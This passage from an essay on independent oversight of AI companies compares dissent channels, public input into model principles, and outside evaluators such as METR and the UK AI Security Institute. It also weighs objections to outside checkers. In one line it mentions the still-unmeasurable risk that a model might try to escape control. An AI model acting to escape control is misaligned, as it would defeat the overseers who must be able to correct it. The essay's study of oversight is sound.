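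The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, has used a procedure of this kind for decades. An employee who disagrees with an official position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues, including one chosen from the dissenter's list, examines the disagreement and reports to a senior manager, who must give a written decision. The dissenter can appeal that decision. Unlike a suggestion box, the procedure requires the manager, in Bovens's terms, to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it.

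The commission forbids retaliation, but employees still fear it. In a 2018 study by its own staff, some employees said that raising concerns had damaged their careers, and others said they had kept quiet because they expected the same. Retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of a slow promotion or a dull assignment. An AI company would face the same difficulty, and many of its staff also hold shares that would lose value if their warning became public. The surrogate in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would help, though in a team of five the manager could probably guess who had complained.

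A dissent channel would suit people like Jan Leike, who had a specific complaint about OpenAI's priorities and could only resign and post about it. It would also bring out sincere objections, which Nemeth found more useful than those of an appointed critic. But it can't bring out objections that nobody holds, so if a company hires only people who accept its forecast, staff will use the channel to complain about how they run a test, and rarely about whether they are testing for the right danger.

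Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US government system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Anyone in government could write such a message, and a single agency sent it to all the recipients at once. An AI developer could apply the same principle by letting any engineer alert the board, the safety team and an outside evaluator at the same time, so that no single manager could delay the warning.

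### Consulting the public and religious leaders

People outside the laboratories may object to things that no employee would question. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles, and Anthropic trained a small model on them.

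About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Ordinary people could therefore help choose a model's principles without making the model worse, at least when the model was small.

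The selection method affected what they could contribute. Polis ranks a statement by estimating the share of each opinion group that agrees with it and multiplying the shares. With two groups, a statement supported by 90% of one and 30% of the other scores 0.27, while a statement supported by 60% of each scores 0.36, although average support is 60% in both cases. The method is a fair way to find rules that most people can accept, but it also filters out objections that a minority feels strongly about. Those may be the objections that a lab worried about its blind spots most needs to hear.

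Anthropic kept control over how to use the results. In 2024 it added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models and credited the experiment. The participants had this influence only because the company agreed with them, and they had no way to object if it ignored their other views. Nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models, release them or keep its promise to pause.

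The company's 2026 meetings with religious leaders gave participants even less of a formal role. The Catholic Herald, citing The New York Times, reports that co-founder Christopher Olah consulted them about how to give Claude good morals and whether AI systems might be conscious. These guests probably held very different beliefs from Anthropic's staff, and could question ideas about morality and the mind that many effective altruists take for granted. But the company chose the guests and the questions, and it doesn't have to explain what it does with the answers.

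Scholars have also argued for a broader field, which could give critics more expertise. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* in 2023 that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because harm also depends on the people and institutions that use it. They wanted people from a wider range of disciplines and perspectives to decide what safety means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found a great deal of practical work on current systems. They argued that defining safety by existential risk may drive away researchers who want to make AI safe but doubt that it poses such a risk.

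Their case doesn't depend on existential risk being unimportant. A field that includes people with other reasons to study safety has more potential auditors, reviewers and employees who don't share the movement's expectations. The laboratories would still have to give some of these people access to internal evidence and respond to their comments on it.

### How the checks compare

These arrangements give outsiders different combinations of access and power.

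| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Does the checker publish? | Different assumptions from the lab? | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Like an employee's, with some exclusions | Yes, with narrow redactions | Mostly not | Anthropic decides |
| SecureBio's review | Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of the risk report | Only with approval | Partly | Anthropic decides |
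| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | Models for testing | Yes | Partly | Public criticism, no power to stop a release |
| California and New York laws | State officials | Taxpayers | Published frameworks and incident reports | Developers publish their frameworks | Possibly | Fines |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Depends on the auditor | State enforcement, not yet tested |
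| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | Not settled | Not settled | Depends on the auditor | No penalty in the voluntary accord |
| Dissent channel on the nuclear model | Managers, with a say for the dissenter | The employer | Internal records | Sometimes | Rarely | A written decision and an appeal |
| Public constitution, 2023 | The organisers recruited a sample | The organisers | No internal records | Organisers published the results | Yes, though the method favoured agreement | Anthropic decides |
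| Religious leaders, 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Conversations with staff | Free to comment | Yes | Anthropic decides |

Nobody yet has a different outlook from the developers, full access and the power to impose consequences. The people with the deepest access tend to share the developer's assumptions, and people who don't have seen almost no internal information. Only the state laws carry penalties, and the officials who enforce them rely mainly on what companies disclose.

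Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Unlike METR's team, bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adds that banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. Rotation gives examiners less time to form friendships with bank staff. At Anthropic, each of the six METR staff would have to keep up with nearly 900 employees. Krell thinks they will miss a good deal for lack of time.

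### Objections to outside checkers

Developers can object that outsiders don't understand the technology well enough to judge it. METR's experience gives this objection some support. METR changed its view of what might slow AI progress several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers to interpret the data. An evaluator with less expertise would have depended on the company even more.

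People without deep expertise can spot other mistakes. Anyone who read the February survey carefully could have noticed that Anthropic had counted a blank answer as a "no". Expertise also gives insiders less of an advantage on questions where the science is young. Anthropic's engineers know far more than an aviation safety inspector about how to train a model, but neither can yet measure whether a model would try to escape control. The inspector may also know more about how organisations miss warnings. On a mixed team, METR's staff could check the technical work while the inspector asked how the company had chosen what to check.

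Outsiders also have interests of their own. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting company whose clients want to adopt AI and which has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Partisan motives are also a danger. The Blaze objects that METR doesn't share its readers' values, and an administration that treats the AI safety movement as an opponent might choose auditors to embarrass the movement or to declare every model safe. Such auditors would hold different assumptions from the movement's, but that wouldn't make their findings reliable.

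Developers and governments can limit the influence of these motives by using several evaluators with different interests and requiring each to publish its reasons. If METR, Accenture and a university team examined the same evidence and two found a problem that the third did not, readers could ask why. This works only if no single body, whether a developer or a government, selects all three.

A different complaint is that outside checks slow urgent work, but so far they have mostly come too late to do so. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July. METR's reviews appeared 97 and 113 days later, after Anthropic had finished training newer models. At twice the older pace of progress, developers would advance as far in 113 days as they once did in about seven and a half months. If a release had to wait for the review, the delay would cost a company a great deal, especially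 if its rivals didn't wait. A law that covered every developer would spread that cost, and evaluators already working inside the company could begin before training ended. A developer that believes its models may be dangerous also has reason to accept some delay.

The hardest objection, which comes from the critics' own argument, is that METR's evaluators could overlook whatever Anthropic overlooks, even though METR takes no money from AI companies. Its November finding doesn't settle this. METR reported faster progress than Anthropic's threshold decision implied, and according to thezvi its team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the evidence changed their minds. But people in the movement have feared rapid acceleration for two decades, so an evaluator from the movement is well placed to notice it. The finding is weaker evidence of whether METR would recognise a harm that neither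 it nor Anthropic had thought to look for.

Researchers could test that by giving METR and a team from another field, such as aviation safety or public health, the same sample of Anthropic's incident records and asking each to mark the cases that worried it without seeing the other's list. If the lists largely matched, the shared background would matter less than critics think. If the second team marked many cases that METR had not, a third group could judge whether those cases were real dangers.
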